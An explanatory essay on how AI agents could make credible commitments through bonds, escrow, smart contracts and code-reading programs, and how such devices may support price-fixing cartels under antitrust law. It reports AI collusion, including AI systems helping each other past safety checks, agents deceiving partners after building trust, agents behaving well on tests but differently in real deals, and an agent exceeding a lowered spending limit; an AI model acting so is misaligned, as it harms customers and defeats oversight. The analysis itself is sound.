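# Telling useful commitments between AI agents from collusion under antitrust law

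## Why the same promise can help customers or harm them

Antitrust law, called competition law in Europe, forbids rival firms to agree on the prices they charge. It allows many other agreements, because firms that can rely on one another's promises can often do things that none of them could do alone. AI agents may soon make some of these promises to each other. An AI agent is an AI system that acts for a firm or a person, for example by negotiating, buying or setting prices. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei et al., 2025) gives the example of OpenAI's Operator, an agent that compares products and buys goods through a web browser.

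To deal with strangers, such agents need commitment devices, which prevent or penalize breaking a promise. Examples include contracts and escrow, in which a third party holds the money until both sides have performed. Chan and colleagues expect agents to use these existing devices as well as new ones in software. These devices pose a problem for antitrust law because they can make price-fixers' promises to each other believable, just as they do an honest supplier's promises to customers.

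### One deposit, two promises

Suppose two electric bicycle makers, Alder and Birch, compete for sales to the same shops but also supply each other. Alder makes the motors for both brands, and Birch makes the batteries. Late shipments keep halting both assembly lines, so the firms' AI agents strike a deal. Every Monday, each agent pays a $15,000 deposit into an account that neither firm controls and promises to ship its parts by Friday. An agent that ships on time gets its deposit back. If the carrier's records show that an agent shipped late, its deposit goes to charity. Such a deposit is a bond, meaning money that the depositor loses by breaking the promise.

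A month later the agents open another account. Each again puts down $15,000 a week, but this time promises never to sell a bicycle below $1,000. The shops' invoices replace the carrier's records. The rest of the arrangement is the same, and a programmer could turn the delivery promise into the price promise by editing one condition. But the price promise makes Alder and Birch a cartel, a group of competitors that have agreed to fix prices, limit output, rig bids or divide customers.

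### The prisoner's dilemma and the people outside it

Both deposits solve the same problem, the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by letting the other down, whatever the other does, yet both do better if neither does this than if both do. The mathematician Albert Tucker introduced the story of the two prisoners in a lecture at Stanford. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* also reports Howard Raiffa's view that economists had probably understood the underlying problem long before 1950.

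Suppose a bicycle costs $600 to make and the firms can charge only $1,000 or $800. The shops buy 100 bicycles a week at $1,000 and 120 at $800. They always buy from the cheaper firm and split their orders evenly when the prices match. If both firms charge $1,000, each sells 50 bicycles at a margin of $400 and earns $20,000. If Birch alone drops to $800, it sells all 120 at a margin of $200 and earns $24,000, while Alder earns nothing. If both drop, each sells 60 and earns $12,000. The table gives the weekly profits in thousands of dollars, Alder's first.

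| | Birch keeps the promise | Birch breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| **Alder keeps the promise** | 20, 20 | 0, 24 |
| **Alder breaks it** | 24, 0 | 12, 12 |

Without a deposit, Alder earns more by breaking its promise, whether Birch keeps its own ($24,000 against $20,000) or breaks it ($12,000 against $0). Birch is in the same position, so in a single week both charge $800. If a firm that cheats loses a $15,000 deposit, cheating a faithful partner earns only $9,000, compared with $20,000 for keeping the promise. If the other firm cheats, cheating too loses $3,000, while keeping the promise earns nothing. Keeping the promise is therefore the better choice whatever the other firm does. Any deposit above $12,000 has this effect. If a firm already expects its rival to keep its promise, any deposit above $4,000 is enough.

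The same table can describe the deliveries. A firm that ships late while its partner ships on time gets its parts and can also put its workers on more profitable orders. A firm that ships on time but receives nothing has an idle assembly line. If the profits were the same in both cases, a game theorist who saw only the table could not tell whether the firms were promising to deliver on time or to keep prices high.

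The two cases differ in their effect on the shops and their riders, who do not appear in the table. These customers are not players in the cartel's game, so they make no promise and have no veto. Punctual deliveries get them their bicycles when they expected them. The price floor makes them pay $200 more for each of 100 bicycles, or $20,000 a week. They also buy 20 fewer bicycles, which adds about $2,000 to their loss if demand falls in a straight line between the two prices. The two firms together gain $16,000, so customers lose $6,000 more than the firms gain. That difference is what the 20 bicycles would have been worth to their buyers, minus the cost of making them.

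Economics textbooks show that the same kind of cooperation can do good or harm. Macmillan's *The Prisoner's Dilemma* applies one game to both oil producers and fishing fleets. In each case, cooperating means producing less, which sustains a cartel among the oil producers but protects the fish when the fleets do it. CORE Econ's *Unit 8 Supply and demand* describes a three-firm market where a cartel fails because each member would rather cut its price. It adds that this failure may be the better outcome once the benefit to consumers is included.

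Researchers studying cooperation between AI systems recognised this problem early. In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) proposed a research programme to make AI systems better at cooperating, and listed harm to people outside the cooperating group, for example through collusion, among its possible downsides. They still expected large and widely shared gains in cooperative ability to be good on the whole, partly because the benefit to those who cooperate is a first-order effect and the harm to outsiders a second-order one. But a second-order effect can be the larger of the two, as the harm to outsiders is in the bicycle market. Dafoe and colleagues call it an open question when the positive effects dominate.

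They also ask whether commitments that several parties make together, such as contracts, might favour cooperation over coercion more than one-sided commitments do. This seems plausible for threats, since few people would agree to be threatened. But requiring consent does not screen out cartels, because every member of a cartel consents. Chan and colleagues hope that agents will agree to hold back from risky activities as long as others do the same. This is a conditional commitment, which is a promise to act in a certain way if the other side does, or must do, the same. A seller's promise not to cut its price as long as a competitor does not cut its own has the same form.

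### What economists and courts mean by collusion

In economics, collusion is conduct by which rivals keep prices above the competitive level, with or without an agreement. *Regulating Collusion* (Chassang and Ortner, 2022), a review of research on detecting and prosecuting collusion, defines a firm as competing if it sets the price that earns it the most in the current period, given what it expects the other firms to do. Firms collude when they settle on higher prices and none of them gains by cutting its own, because the others would reward restraint and punish a price cut.

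Rivals can keep prices high without any agreement or communication, by watching and reacting to one another. This is called tacit collusion. Suppose Alder and Birch have no deposits and compete every week, and each expects the other to answer a price cut by charging $800 from then on. Cutting its price would earn a firm an extra $4,000 this week but lose it $8,000 in every later week. Unless a firm cares very little about the future, it will keep its price at $1,000.

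The economic definition leaves some cases unclear. A firm that misjudges its rivals may charge too much by mistake, and Chassang and Ortner stress that failing to compete in their sense is not proof of collusion. They also mention the Diamond paradox, in which shoppers bear a cost each time they look for another price, so every seller may charge the monopoly price without any scheme of rewards and punishments.

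Courts look for an agreement. In a 2010 case about the price of text messages, Judge Richard Posner observed that US law "does not require sellers to compete" and forbids only their agreeing or conspiring not to. Tacit collusion can therefore be lawful even where it costs customers as much as a cartel would. Stephen Breyer, in an opinion that Chassang and Ortner quote, accepted that such pricing is undesirable but favored leaving it alone because a court can hardly order a firm to set prices without regard to how its competitors will react.

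Chassang and Ortner are unsure whether courts object to communication itself or require proof of it because they fear punishing innocent firms. The difference could matter a lot for AI agents. Better evidence, such as a pricing program that an expert can read and test, might justify a wider prohibition if courts are worried about error, but it would change little if they object to communication itself.

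### When the cooperating parties are AI systems

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, define AI collusion as unwanted cooperation between AI systems. The other two failures in their classification, miscoordination and conflict, are failures to cooperate when people would have wanted it. Their definition of collusion is much wider than the economic or the legal one. It requires neither a price nor an intention, and it also covers AI systems that help one another get past a safety check.

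Lawyers and economists usually call collusion explicit if the parties communicate and tacit if they do not. Hammond and colleagues think this distinction may fail for agents that communicate very differently from humans. They add, from information theory, that two decisions can become correlated only if information reaches both from some source, which for AI agents may be a common cause instead of a message. Suppose that Alder and Birch rent copies of the same AI model. Each copy might settle on $1,000 because it reasons just as the other does and can work out that the other will reach the same answer. An economist would probably call this tacit collusion, but someone who saw the common model as a channel of communication between the firms might disagree.

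The definition is of limited use as a test for lawful conduct because it leaves open which cooperation is unwanted. Hammond and colleagues give competitive markets as the standard example, but Alder and Birch make both of their promises as competitors, so the example doesn't separate one promise from the other. Hammond and colleagues also call the power to make credible commitments "dual-use", though the dangers they discuss there are mostly threats and extortion. For instance, a hacker who can credibly promise to restore stolen data will collect more ransom. A price-fixing bond is a different sort of misuse because it binds only people who want to be bound.

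### The outline of US and EU law

Section 1 of the *Sherman Act*, which the U.S. Congress passed in 1890, bans every contract, combination or conspiracy in restraint of trade among the states or with foreign nations. A violation is a felony, with fines of up to $100 million for a company and $1 million for an individual, and up to ten years in prison. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US antitrust law, explains that price fixing, bid rigging and market division are illegal per se, meaning that courts consider them so harmful by nature that they are always unlawful. In *Addyston Pipe* (1899), members of a pipe cartel argued that their agreed prices were fair, but the Supreme Court ruled against them because a fair price is no defence. Courts judge agreements that are not inherently harmful under the "rule of reason". According to the FTC, this inquiry focuses on the nature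 of the agreement, the harm it could do and whether it is reasonably necessary to achieve its benefits to competition.

The European Union's counterpart is Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. It prohibits agreements between firms, decisions by their associations and concerted practices that may affect trade between member states and have the restriction of competition as their "object or effect". Price fixing is first on its list of examples. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the applicability of Article 101* (2023) describe an agreement as a concurrence of wills. In a concerted practice, firms stop short of an agreement but knowingly replace the risks of competition with practical cooperation, and then act on the market as a result. A restriction "by object" is harmful enough by nature that the authority need not examine its effects. To identify such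 restrictions, the Commission looks at the agreement's content, aims and economic and legal context, but need not prove intent. For other agreements, it must find a likely and appreciable harm to price, output, quality or some other aspect of competition. Article 101 also has an exception for agreements that benefit consumers enough. Its text makes that exception available to any agreement, so the "by object" category is less absolute than the American one, at least on paper.

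The price floor falls into the forbidden category in both the United States and the European Union, so no prosecutor would have to calculate the $22,000 that it costs customers each week. Authorities would normally examine the effects of the delivery promise before judging it. That promise might still raise concern, because each firm can use weekly shipping records to estimate roughly how many bicycles the other is about to build, and the Commission warns that cooperation that discloses sensitive information can make collusion more likely.

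### Distrust and evidence

Action against cartels has long relied on two assumptions, one of which is that cartel members distrust one another. Each could earn more by cheating, as the table shows, and a member whose partner cheats cannot go to court over it, because Article 101 makes a price-fixing agreement automatically void. Competition authorities increase this distrust through leniency programmes, which spare the first member to confess from punishment. A bond that pays out automatically works without a court or trust between the firms, as long as both trust the account holding the money. Some arrangements do not need the money either. In a program equilibrium, programs read one another's code before they act, and no player gains by submitting a different program.

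The other assumption is that coordination leaves evidence. Firms that try to settle on a price without communicating may misread one another, which is expensive, and Chassang and Ortner cite laboratory experiments in which communication was important for cooperation. So cartels tend to communicate, which leaves emails and witnesses, and courts have come to depend on such evidence. The statute does not mention overt communication, but Chassang and Ortner find that in practice a successful prosecution seems to need proof of it, and that unusual prices alone rarely suffice.

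AI agents could upset this assumption in either direction. Two copies of one model can arrive at the same price without exchanging any message for an investigator to find. A bond, by contrast, leaves a record of its condition and of the money paid in. Alder cannot rely on Birch's promise without some way to check it, and an investigator may be able to read the same terms that Alder checks. Whether an investigator can do so depends on how the engineers build the system, because cryptography can prove a fact to one party while hiding it from everyone else.

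## How AI agents can make promises that others can check and enforce

Commitment devices verify a promise by showing what the other agent will do or has done, and enforce it by preventing or penalizing a breach. The delivery deal between Alder and Birch uses the carrier's records to verify their promises and deposits to enforce them. The account holder needs the records to know whose deposit to give to charity. Without the deposits, Alder could use the records only to find out that Birch had broken its promise.

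A deposit only penalises a breach, while some other devices prevent one. *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (Sun, Stephenson and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar choice for software. The parties can use cryptography to guarantee that a commitment holds, or they can be "optimistic" and rely on monitoring and penalties. In 2023 most working systems were optimistic because the cryptography was complex and slow.

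### Programs that read each other

An agent can put its promise into a short program, let the program act for it and show the code to the other side. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, studied games in which every player does this and the programs read one another before choosing a move. He built on John von Neumann's idea that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. His simplest example keeps the promise if the other program's text is identical to its own, and otherwise breaks it. Later authors call this program CliqueBot.

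Suppose that Alder and Birch both submit CliqueBot for one week. Each program finds that the other is a copy of itself, so both keep the promise and each firm earns $20,000. If Birch instead submits a program that always breaks the promise, Alder's CliqueBot finds that the program's text differs from its own and breaks the promise too, so each firm earns $12,000. Birch cannot earn more by submitting any other text, because CliqueBot would still break the promise, and $12,000 is the most that a firm can earn against a rival that does so. Neither firm gains by switching from CliqueBot to a different program, so the two CliqueBots are a program equilibrium.

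The firms cooperate (game theorists' term for keeping the promise, as opposed to defecting) in a single week, with no deposit and no future dealings. Reading the programs' text is enough to verify the promise. Enforcement depends on the rule that the programs make the final move. If Birch could submit CliqueBot, wait for Alder's program to cooperate, and then ship late anyway, cooperation would no longer be an equilibrium.

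Tennenholtz extended the idea to other games and to any number of players. All players submit the same program, which assigns each of them a strategy. If one player submits a different program, the others' programs switch to moves that hold down that player's payoff. Such programs can sustain any combination of strategies that gives every player at least the payoff the others could hold it to, which is $12,000 for Alder and Birch. Two programs that always defect are also an equilibrium, so inspectable code doesn't guarantee cooperation.

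CliqueBot compares only the programs' text, so if Birch's engineers rename a variable, the two programs defect against each other although they follow the same rule. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, by Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, calls Tennenholtz's equilibria "very brittle". It studies programs that run the other program to see what it does, so that two programs that act alike get the same treatment. A naive version never finishes, because each program runs the other, which runs the first again, and so on.

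### Cooperation by proof

Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, analyse DupocBot (short for "defect unless proof of cooperation"), a program that reasons about another program's code. It searches every possible proof up to a set length for one showing that the other program will cooperate with it. If it finds one, it cooperates, and otherwise it defects.

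DupocBot cooperates with a program that always cooperates, because it finds a proof that the program will do so. If the other program always defects, no such proof exists in a sound proof system, so DupocBot's search fails and it defects. Soundness also means that no program can exploit DupocBot, because it cooperates only when it has a proof that the other program will cooperate too.

When two DupocBots meet, both cooperate if the length limit is high enough. This result is less obvious, because each cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other will, which depends on whether the other finds a proof about the first. The reason they cooperate is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955.

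Since the two programs are identical, both look for a proof of the same statement C, "DupocBot cooperates with DupocBot". A proof of C would cause both programs to cooperate, so the proof system can establish from the code alone that if C is provable, then C is true. Löb showed that a system that can prove this conditional can also prove C itself. His argument uses a sentence L that means "if L is provable, then C is true". If L is provable, the system can also prove that L is provable, and by combining the two it can prove C. But if C is provable, C is true. So if L is provable, then C is true, which is what L states. This reasoning is therefore a proof of L, and C follows. In 2019, Critch adapted the theorem to proofs of limited length, which a program with a finite search needs.

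The same logic can work against cooperation. CupodBot, which Critch and colleagues define as DupocBot's mirror image, cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other program will defect. Two CupodBots defect against each other, because a proof of defection is just as self-fulfilling as a proof of cooperation. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) settled an open problem by proving that when DupocBot and CupodBot meet, DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates. So an agent may have all of another agent's code and still find it hard to work out what the code will do.

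Searching through every possible proof is also far too slow in practice. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) proposes using language models to interpret the other side's code approximately. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested how well language models predict what such programs will do, and had models write programs to play against each other. Some of the resulting strategies were cooperative and others were deceptive. An agent that interprets code approximately lacks DupocBot's guarantee, because it can misread a deceptive program and lose by cooperating with it.

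### The commitment folk theorem

In *A commitment folk theorem*, Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010) model a conditional commitment as a "device", meaning anything that chooses a player's move in response to the other player's device, such as a program, a lawyer or a newspaper advertisement. They prove that for every game with two players and finitely many moves, there is a set of devices with which the players can reach, in equilibrium, any average payoffs the game allows, provided that each player gets at least the level to which the other could hold it. Either player can decline to commit and simply play the game.

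Economists already knew that players can reach all these payoffs if they meet repeatedly and can punish one another later. Commitment devices give the same result in a single meeting. They also go further than Tennenholtz's programs, because they let the players share a lottery that neither can rig. In one of the paper's examples, two players can each fight or give way. If only one fights, that player gets 10 and the other gets nothing. If both fight, each gets 2, and if neither does, both get nothing. A shared coin toss to decide who gives way gives each player an average of 5. If they randomise separately, with the same odds, each can average at most about 3.1, because sometimes both fight and sometimes neither does.

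Conditional promises can also contradict each other. If two shops each advertise that they will undercut any competitor by $50, no pair of prices makes both advertisements true. Kalai and colleagues avoid this by having each commitment device respond to the other device (here, the text of the other shop's advertisement) rather than to the price it produces.

The theorem doesn't predict which result the players will reach, and mutual defection is possible. Kalai and colleagues add that their devices are mathematical constructs that may not be natural in real life. The theorem applies equally to a price floor and a delivery schedule.

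### When agents see only part of each other

Real agents seldom see each other's full code. A buyer's agent may be able to question a seller's AI model without seeing the numbers that determine its answers, or may know only which company made it. Duclaux and colleagues extend the theory to such cases and let a designer control what the agents can see. In their model, a program receives a list of probabilities instead of the other program's text. The list states how likely the opponent is to be each program in a fixed set. The program adds up the probabilities of those it would cooperate with, and cooperates if the total reaches a threshold, called its caution level. At a caution level of 0.8, for example, it cooperates if the opponent is at least 80% likely to be one of those programs.

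Duclaux and colleagues tested the model on a prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator loses 1. The players could choose among eight programs, including DupocBot, CupodBot, one that always cooperates and one that always defects. The researchers calculated the equilibria, then simulated populations in which programs that earn more become more common.

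When the programs could see each other completely, some equilibria had full cooperation and others had full defection. In one other equilibrium, both players cooperated with probability 11/18. Every simulated population ended up cooperating fully. DupocBot was the only program that appeared in all the fully cooperative equilibria, where each player chose it with probability at least 1/9.

They then varied transparency, measured as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that a program's information removes. At 0 a program has no information about its opponent, and at 1 it has enough to identify the opponent exactly. Cooperation appeared abruptly as transparency rose. At a caution level of 0.8, every equilibrium was mutual defection when transparency was 0.47, but at 0.48 a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared and every simulated population reached it. Less cautious programs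 needed less information. At a caution level of 0.5, full cooperation began at a transparency of 0.14 if the information concerned how programs behave, and at 0.07 if it concerned how similar their code is. At a caution level of 1, full cooperation required complete transparency.

These thresholds apply to eight toy programs, so they give little indication of how much two commercial AI agents would need to know about each other. They also depend on one answer to an open question in logic about how long a proof must be to show that another proof search will fail. If the opposite answer is correct, full cooperation still appears at high transparency, but there is no longer a single threshold.

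A more general theorem in the same paper assumes that each player can always replace its program with one that looks the same to the opponent but acts differently. If the players also don't randomise over programs, the equilibria have the same outcomes as in the game without programs, so both players defect in the prisoner's dilemma. Information about another agent therefore helps only if it reveals how that agent will act. For example, testing an agent on known questions achieves little if its owner can make it behave well on those questions and differently in real transactions.

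### Escrow, smart contracts and proofs about hidden data

Escrow doesn't require agents to inspect each other's code, because they need to trust only the third party that holds the money. A smart contract replaces that party with code on a shared ledger, such as a blockchain, which is a record that many computers maintain together. Chan and colleagues explain that one agent can write a contract that pays another under certain conditions, and the other agent can verify the terms on the blockchain. Once the money is in the contract, the code pays it out when the conditions are met, and the first agent cannot refuse. Smart contracts don't need to be adapted for AI agents.

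But a smart contract can enforce only what it controls. If two agents exchange digital assets, the code can make both transfers or neither, which makes a breach impossible. The code can't load batteries onto a truck, so for Birch's deliveries it can only take a deposit. Birch's $15,000 deposit would not stop Birch from shipping late in a week when a rush order is worth $50,000. Sun and colleagues warn that penalties fail in this way when a breach is occasionally very profitable, and they mention incidents that caused a loss of $20 million.

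A shared ledger doesn't completely remove the intermediary either. Some computer has to put the transactions in order, and its operator can see them before they take effect. Sun and colleagues, several of whom work for blockchain organisations, describe how operators use this to place their own trades just before or just after someone else's.

Open code and open records can also give away business secrets. Cryptography can avoid this by letting a party prove that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for Australia's industry department, gives the example of an agent that proves it has sufficient funds without disclosing its account balance. Birch could prove that it has enough batteries for Friday's shipment without revealing how many it has made. Such a proof only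 verifies a fact, so enforcing a promise also requires a deposit or a contract.

Agents can also make disclosure conditional, for example by revealing their costs only to an agent that has bound itself to do the same. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* gives examples in which this leads to an efficient result that agents do not reach when they can only reveal information unconditionally.

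### Reputation and legal contracts

A reputation system records how an agent has behaved and shows the record to anyone considering a deal with it, so it verifies only past conduct. The threat of losing future business enforces the agent's promises, so enforcement is weakest when the agent is about to leave the market or the current deal is unusually large. Reid and colleagues describe a strategy they call "last-mile betrayal", in which an agent builds trust over many small deals and then cheats when the stakes are highest.

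Firms can also sign ordinary legal contracts through their agents. The text of a contract shows what a court could order if the other side fails to perform, though not what that side will do. An AI agent is not a legal entity, so someone must be able to show whom it signed for. Chan and colleagues propose "identity binding", which links an agent or its actions to a person or company. The link could serve as evidence that the agent signed on that party's behalf, and it need not be public. Chan and colleagues leave open when the law should enforce commitments between agents. Courts are slower than code, but unlike code they can refuse to enforce a promise because of its content, as they do with price fixing.

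### What the devices could be used for

Chan and colleagues hope that commitment devices will help agents pay for things that benefit many people but that nobody wants to fund alone. Their model is the assurance contract, which the crowdfunding site Kickstarter uses. Backers pay only if total pledges reach a target, so nobody pays for a project that fails for lack of support. The mutual restraint they hope for could include agents that develop AI systems promising one another not to exceed certain levels of capability without adequate safeguards.

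Reid and colleagues focus more on everyday dealings between organisations. They recommend smart contracts and similar devices to protect against deceptive bargaining, such as an agent claiming to have finished a job it has not done. As an example of cooperation on sensitive data, they cite a 2025 trial by Swift, the interbank payment network, in which 13 banks got better at detecting fraud by sharing patterns but not customer data.

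Reid and colleagues also consider resources that many agents share, such as the water in a reservoir. In one simulation they cite, language models with neutral instructions usually exhausted such a resource quickly, although a sustainable strategy was available. If one organisation tells its own agents to use less, it leaves more for the others to take. Reid and colleagues therefore want quotas, prices or rationing that bind everyone.

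### Where the devices fail

Being able to inspect an agent's code helps little unless the inspected program is the one that runs. Birch could show Alder one program and run another, or run the right program and let a manager cancel the shipment. Chan and colleagues note that if a commitment is made by changing an AI model's weights, the model's user can still shut it down. Firms that want to keep their models secret may ask a third party to vouch for them. Sun and colleagues point out that the third party then has a reason to take bribes, since no single agent can prove that the third party lied. Cryptography can replace the third party by proving which model produced an answer, but in 2023 this took 10 to 20 times as long as running the model alone, even for models as small as GPT-2.

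Modern AI models are also hard to understand, even for someone who has the right model. Leskelä, in *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, compares them with brains, noting that researchers have mapped all 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* but still mostly can't explain how they work together. She suggests that AI systems might jointly build a much more powerful system to judge whether their promises are sincere, but doubts that the gains would justify the effort. An agent can avoid part of the problem by having a short program that others can read carry out the promised action. This works for a payment, but not for a task that needs the model's judgement.

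Reputation is especially vulnerable to false identities. One party can register many agents, have them praise one another and abandon any agent whose record turns bad. According to Reid and colleagues, researchers traced more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, to only about 17,000 people. Tying each agent to a verified person or company would prevent this, but no one has the authority to require it in open networks. A deposit is less vulnerable because a party that forfeits one can't recover the money by registering a new agent.

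A contract in code also depends on the information it receives. The delivery contract's only evidence of a truck is the carrier's record. If that record is wrong because the carrier made a mistake or took a bribe, the code penalizes the wrong firm. Chan and colleagues see this as the main limit on smart contracts, because many agreements concern physical things with no reliable digital connection to the ledger.

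Even accurate information does not help if the terms are incomplete. Reid and colleagues warn that two organisations' agents can use a word such as "deadline" in different senses without noticing. "Ship by Friday" might mean that the batteries leave Birch's warehouse by Friday or that they reach Alder by then, and it doesn't say what happens if the batteries arrive on time but don't work. Code applies the condition its programmer wrote, whereas a judge can ask what the parties meant.

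Mistakes in a smart contract are hard to correct, because the contract is credible only if neither side can change it at will. Suppose a strike stops all deliveries and both firms would rather suspend the deal. Unless the programmer included a way to pause the contract, the code will keep taking their deposits. If either firm can pause it alone, the promise is no longer binding, but if both have to agree, a firm that profits from an error can refuse.

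Reid and colleagues describe a similar problem with a purchasing agent. The owner lowers the agent's spending limit from $20,000 to $10,000 during a negotiation, but the agent checked the limit only at the start and closes a deal above the new limit. They recommend human approval for large or irreversible deals, and a period in which either side can cancel. Both measures reduce the harm from a mistake, but they make the commitment slower and less certain.

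### What exists today

As of late 2026, an agent can put money at risk much more easily than it can prove what it will do. Escrow, legal contracts and smart contracts are all in use, and agents have begun to take part in ordinary commerce. Reid and colleagues report that Mastercard launched a service in Australia in January 2026 that lets cardholders authorise an AI agent to make purchases. Walmart uses agents from the company Pactum to negotiate with suppliers within set limits, though humans still negotiate for the suppliers. Registries of agents' identities and reputations exist only in early forms.

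Programs that cooperate after reading each other's code are still confined to theory and experiments. CliqueBot would be easy to write, but two firms would need a computer they both trust to run the programs and carry out their moves. DupocBot is further from practical use because its search would take far too long to run. Duclaux and colleagues instead proved mathematically what the result would be.

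## What holds a cartel together and what binding promises change

The members of a cartel must agree on terms, notice when one of them cheats, punish the cheat, share the profits and keep newcomers from undercutting them. Economic theory has concentrated on cheating, but *What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006), a review of research on cartels, concludes that entry and the need to adjust the deal to changing conditions are bigger challenges. A bond or an inspectable program mainly helps a cartel prevent and punish cheating. It helps less with the other tasks and can make them harder.

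### Agreeing on terms

A cartel seldom fixes just one price. Stigler (1964), in *A Theory of Oligopoly*, points out that buyers differ in the size and urgency of their orders, how promptly they pay and how often they return goods. Ignoring these differences would cost the cartel profit, so its members usually need a fairly complex price list. Members may also want different prices because their costs differ. Levenstein and Suslow cite research on American pasta makers, who could not sustain a cartel in the 1930s even while a New Deal law allowed one, because the best cartel price for the large, low-cost producers was far from the best price for the small ones.

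Firms that use commitment devices still have to agree on how to divide the profits, because, according to the commitment folk theorem, these devices can support almost any division. If the firms write their commitments in code, they also have to settle the exact terms in advance, whereas an informal agreement can leave the details for later.

### When keeping the promise pays

Suppose two firms sell the same product and customers always buy from the cheaper one. At the cartel price, the firms split $100,000 per period, so each earns C = 50, in thousands of dollars. A firm that undercuts its rival by a dollar takes the whole market and earns about D = 100. If both compete, the price falls to cost and each earns N = 0. The discount factor d, between 0 and 1, is what a dollar in the next period is worth to a firm today. It is low if the firm is impatient or expects to leave the market soon.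 B is a bond that a firm loses at once if it undercuts.

A firm that always keeps the promise earns C + dC + d²C and so on, which adds up to C/(1 − d). A firm that undercuts earns D and loses B. If its rival then competes forever, it earns N in every later period, which is worth dN/(1 − d) today. Keeping the promise is at least as good as breaking it if

C/(1 − d) ≥ D − B + dN/(1 − d).

*Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2010) uses this textbook condition, without the bond, to study how long cartels last. Without a bond, the example requires 50/(1 − d) ≥ 100, so d must be at least 0.5. If cheating goes unnoticed for two periods, the cheater earns 100 twice, and the condition becomes 50/(1 − d) ≥ 100 + 100d. That simplifies to d² ≥ 0.5, so d must be at least about 0.71.

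A bond of 50 reduces the right-hand side to 50, so the condition holds even when d is 0. The firms can then collude in a single round, with no future dealings to protect. At exactly 50, a firm is indifferent between keeping the promise and breaking it, and any larger bond makes keeping it strictly better. A smaller bond reduces the patience the firms need. With a bond of 20, for example, d need only be 0.375. Fines and rewards for confessing would add terms to the condition.

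These thresholds are easier to meet than they look. The discount factor, d, depends on the interest rate and the length of a period. At an interest rate of 10% a year, d is about 0.998 for a one-week period, and it falls to 0.5 only if a period lasts about seven years. Two financially healthy firms that see each other's prices every week therefore don't need a bond. A bond matters more when firms deal only once, when one of them is close to bankruptcy, or when cheating can stay hidden.

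### Watching for secret price cuts

Stigler treated policing a cartel as a problem of information. Rivals match any price cut they discover, so a cut is profitable only while it is secret. If rivals have a chance p of hearing about any one discount, they will hear about at least one of n discounts with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is 1%, that probability is 63% for 100 discounts and more than 99.9% for 1,000. A firm can hardly hide discounts to a thousand small shops, but it may be able to hide a few to large buyers. Stigler therefore predicted that cartels would often hold their prices against small buyers while cutting them for large ones. He also expected cartels to be more effective against governments, because public officials open sealed bids in front of all the bidders.

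By the same formula, when detection is uncertain, the bond in a single round of the example must be at least $50,000 divided by the chance of detection. If the cheat has to offer discounts to 100 buyers, the minimum bond is about $79,000. If ten large buyers make up the whole market, the chance of detection is under 10% and the bond must exceed $520,000. Delay also weakens a bond. If the cheat loses its $50,000 only in the second period of cheating, collusion again requires some patience, with d at least 0.62.

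The price floor between Alder and Birch relies on the shops' invoices. Stigler thought a cartel ultimately has to get prices from the buyers, but a shop with a secret discount has little reason to reveal it. Birch could also keep the invoice at $1,000 and add free helmets or three months' credit. Prices that sellers post online are much easier to check, so a contract could enforce a floor on them more reliably.

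Firms can watch sales instead of prices. Stigler thought fixing market shares was probably the most efficient way to prevent secret price cuts, because a firm gains nothing from a lower price if it can't sell more. He added that fixed shares are usually easy for outsiders to detect, since they leave traces in output records and may require payments between firms. Of the 81 cartels in Levenstein and Suslow's 2010 study, 80% exchanged information on sales, production and prices. In one that sold insulated pipes, members had their auditors certify each firm's yearly sales.

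A shared ledger could do the auditors' work continuously. Cong and He (2017), in *Blockchain Disruption and Smart Contracts*, model sellers who normally see only whether customers come to them. A seller without customers can't tell whether demand has disappeared or a rival has cut its price. If the sellers help keep a ledger that records all sales in the market, they can detect every deviation, which makes collusion easier to sustain. Schrepel (2019), in *Collusion by Blockchain and Smart Contracts*, calls this a "visibility effect" for the colluders and contrasts it with an "opacity effect" for outsiders, including competition authorities. But a ledger shows only the sales that firms put on it, so Birch could still sell bicycles for cash and leave those sales off.

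### Punishing without a price war

Firms that can't observe cheating directly may have to punish one another even when nobody has cheated. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, study a cartel whose members choose how much to produce but can't see one another's output. They see only the market price, which falls if a member produces too much or if demand is weak. The members therefore agree on a trigger price. Whenever the market price drops below it, they all compete for a fixed number of periods and then go back to restricting output.

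In this equilibrium no firm ever cheats, and every firm knows it. They still carry out the price war because, if they ignored low prices, each would gain by producing more. Overproducing raises profit now but makes a price war more likely, and in equilibrium the extra profit exactly offsets the added risk. Green and Porter give an example in which the price falls below the trigger in 2.5% of normal weeks and each price war lasts ten weeks. The cartel then has about one price war a year and spends a fifth of its time competing. These figures are close to Porter's estimates for an American rail freight cartel of the 1880s. In this model price wars sustain the cartel, although economists had often taken them as a sign that a cartel was failing.

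A bond can be a cheaper punishment. If forfeiture depends on each firm's own prices, only the cheat pays, and the other members keep charging the cartel price. But if it depends on the market price, innocent firms will lose their deposits whenever demand is weak. Giving a forfeited deposit to the other members keeps the money inside the cartel, but also gives them a reason to make false accusations.

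Real cartels seem to avoid price wars where they can. Levenstein and Suslow's review describes sugar refiners who ignored or matched violations instead of starting a price war, and bromine producers who usually negotiated a payment. It also reports Suslow's finding that international cartels between the world wars lasted longer when they had self-imposed penalties. This is probably the closest historical evidence on bonds. It may overstate their effect, because firms that trust each other enough to accept penalties may also be better at cooperating in other ways.

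### Algorithms that are slow to change

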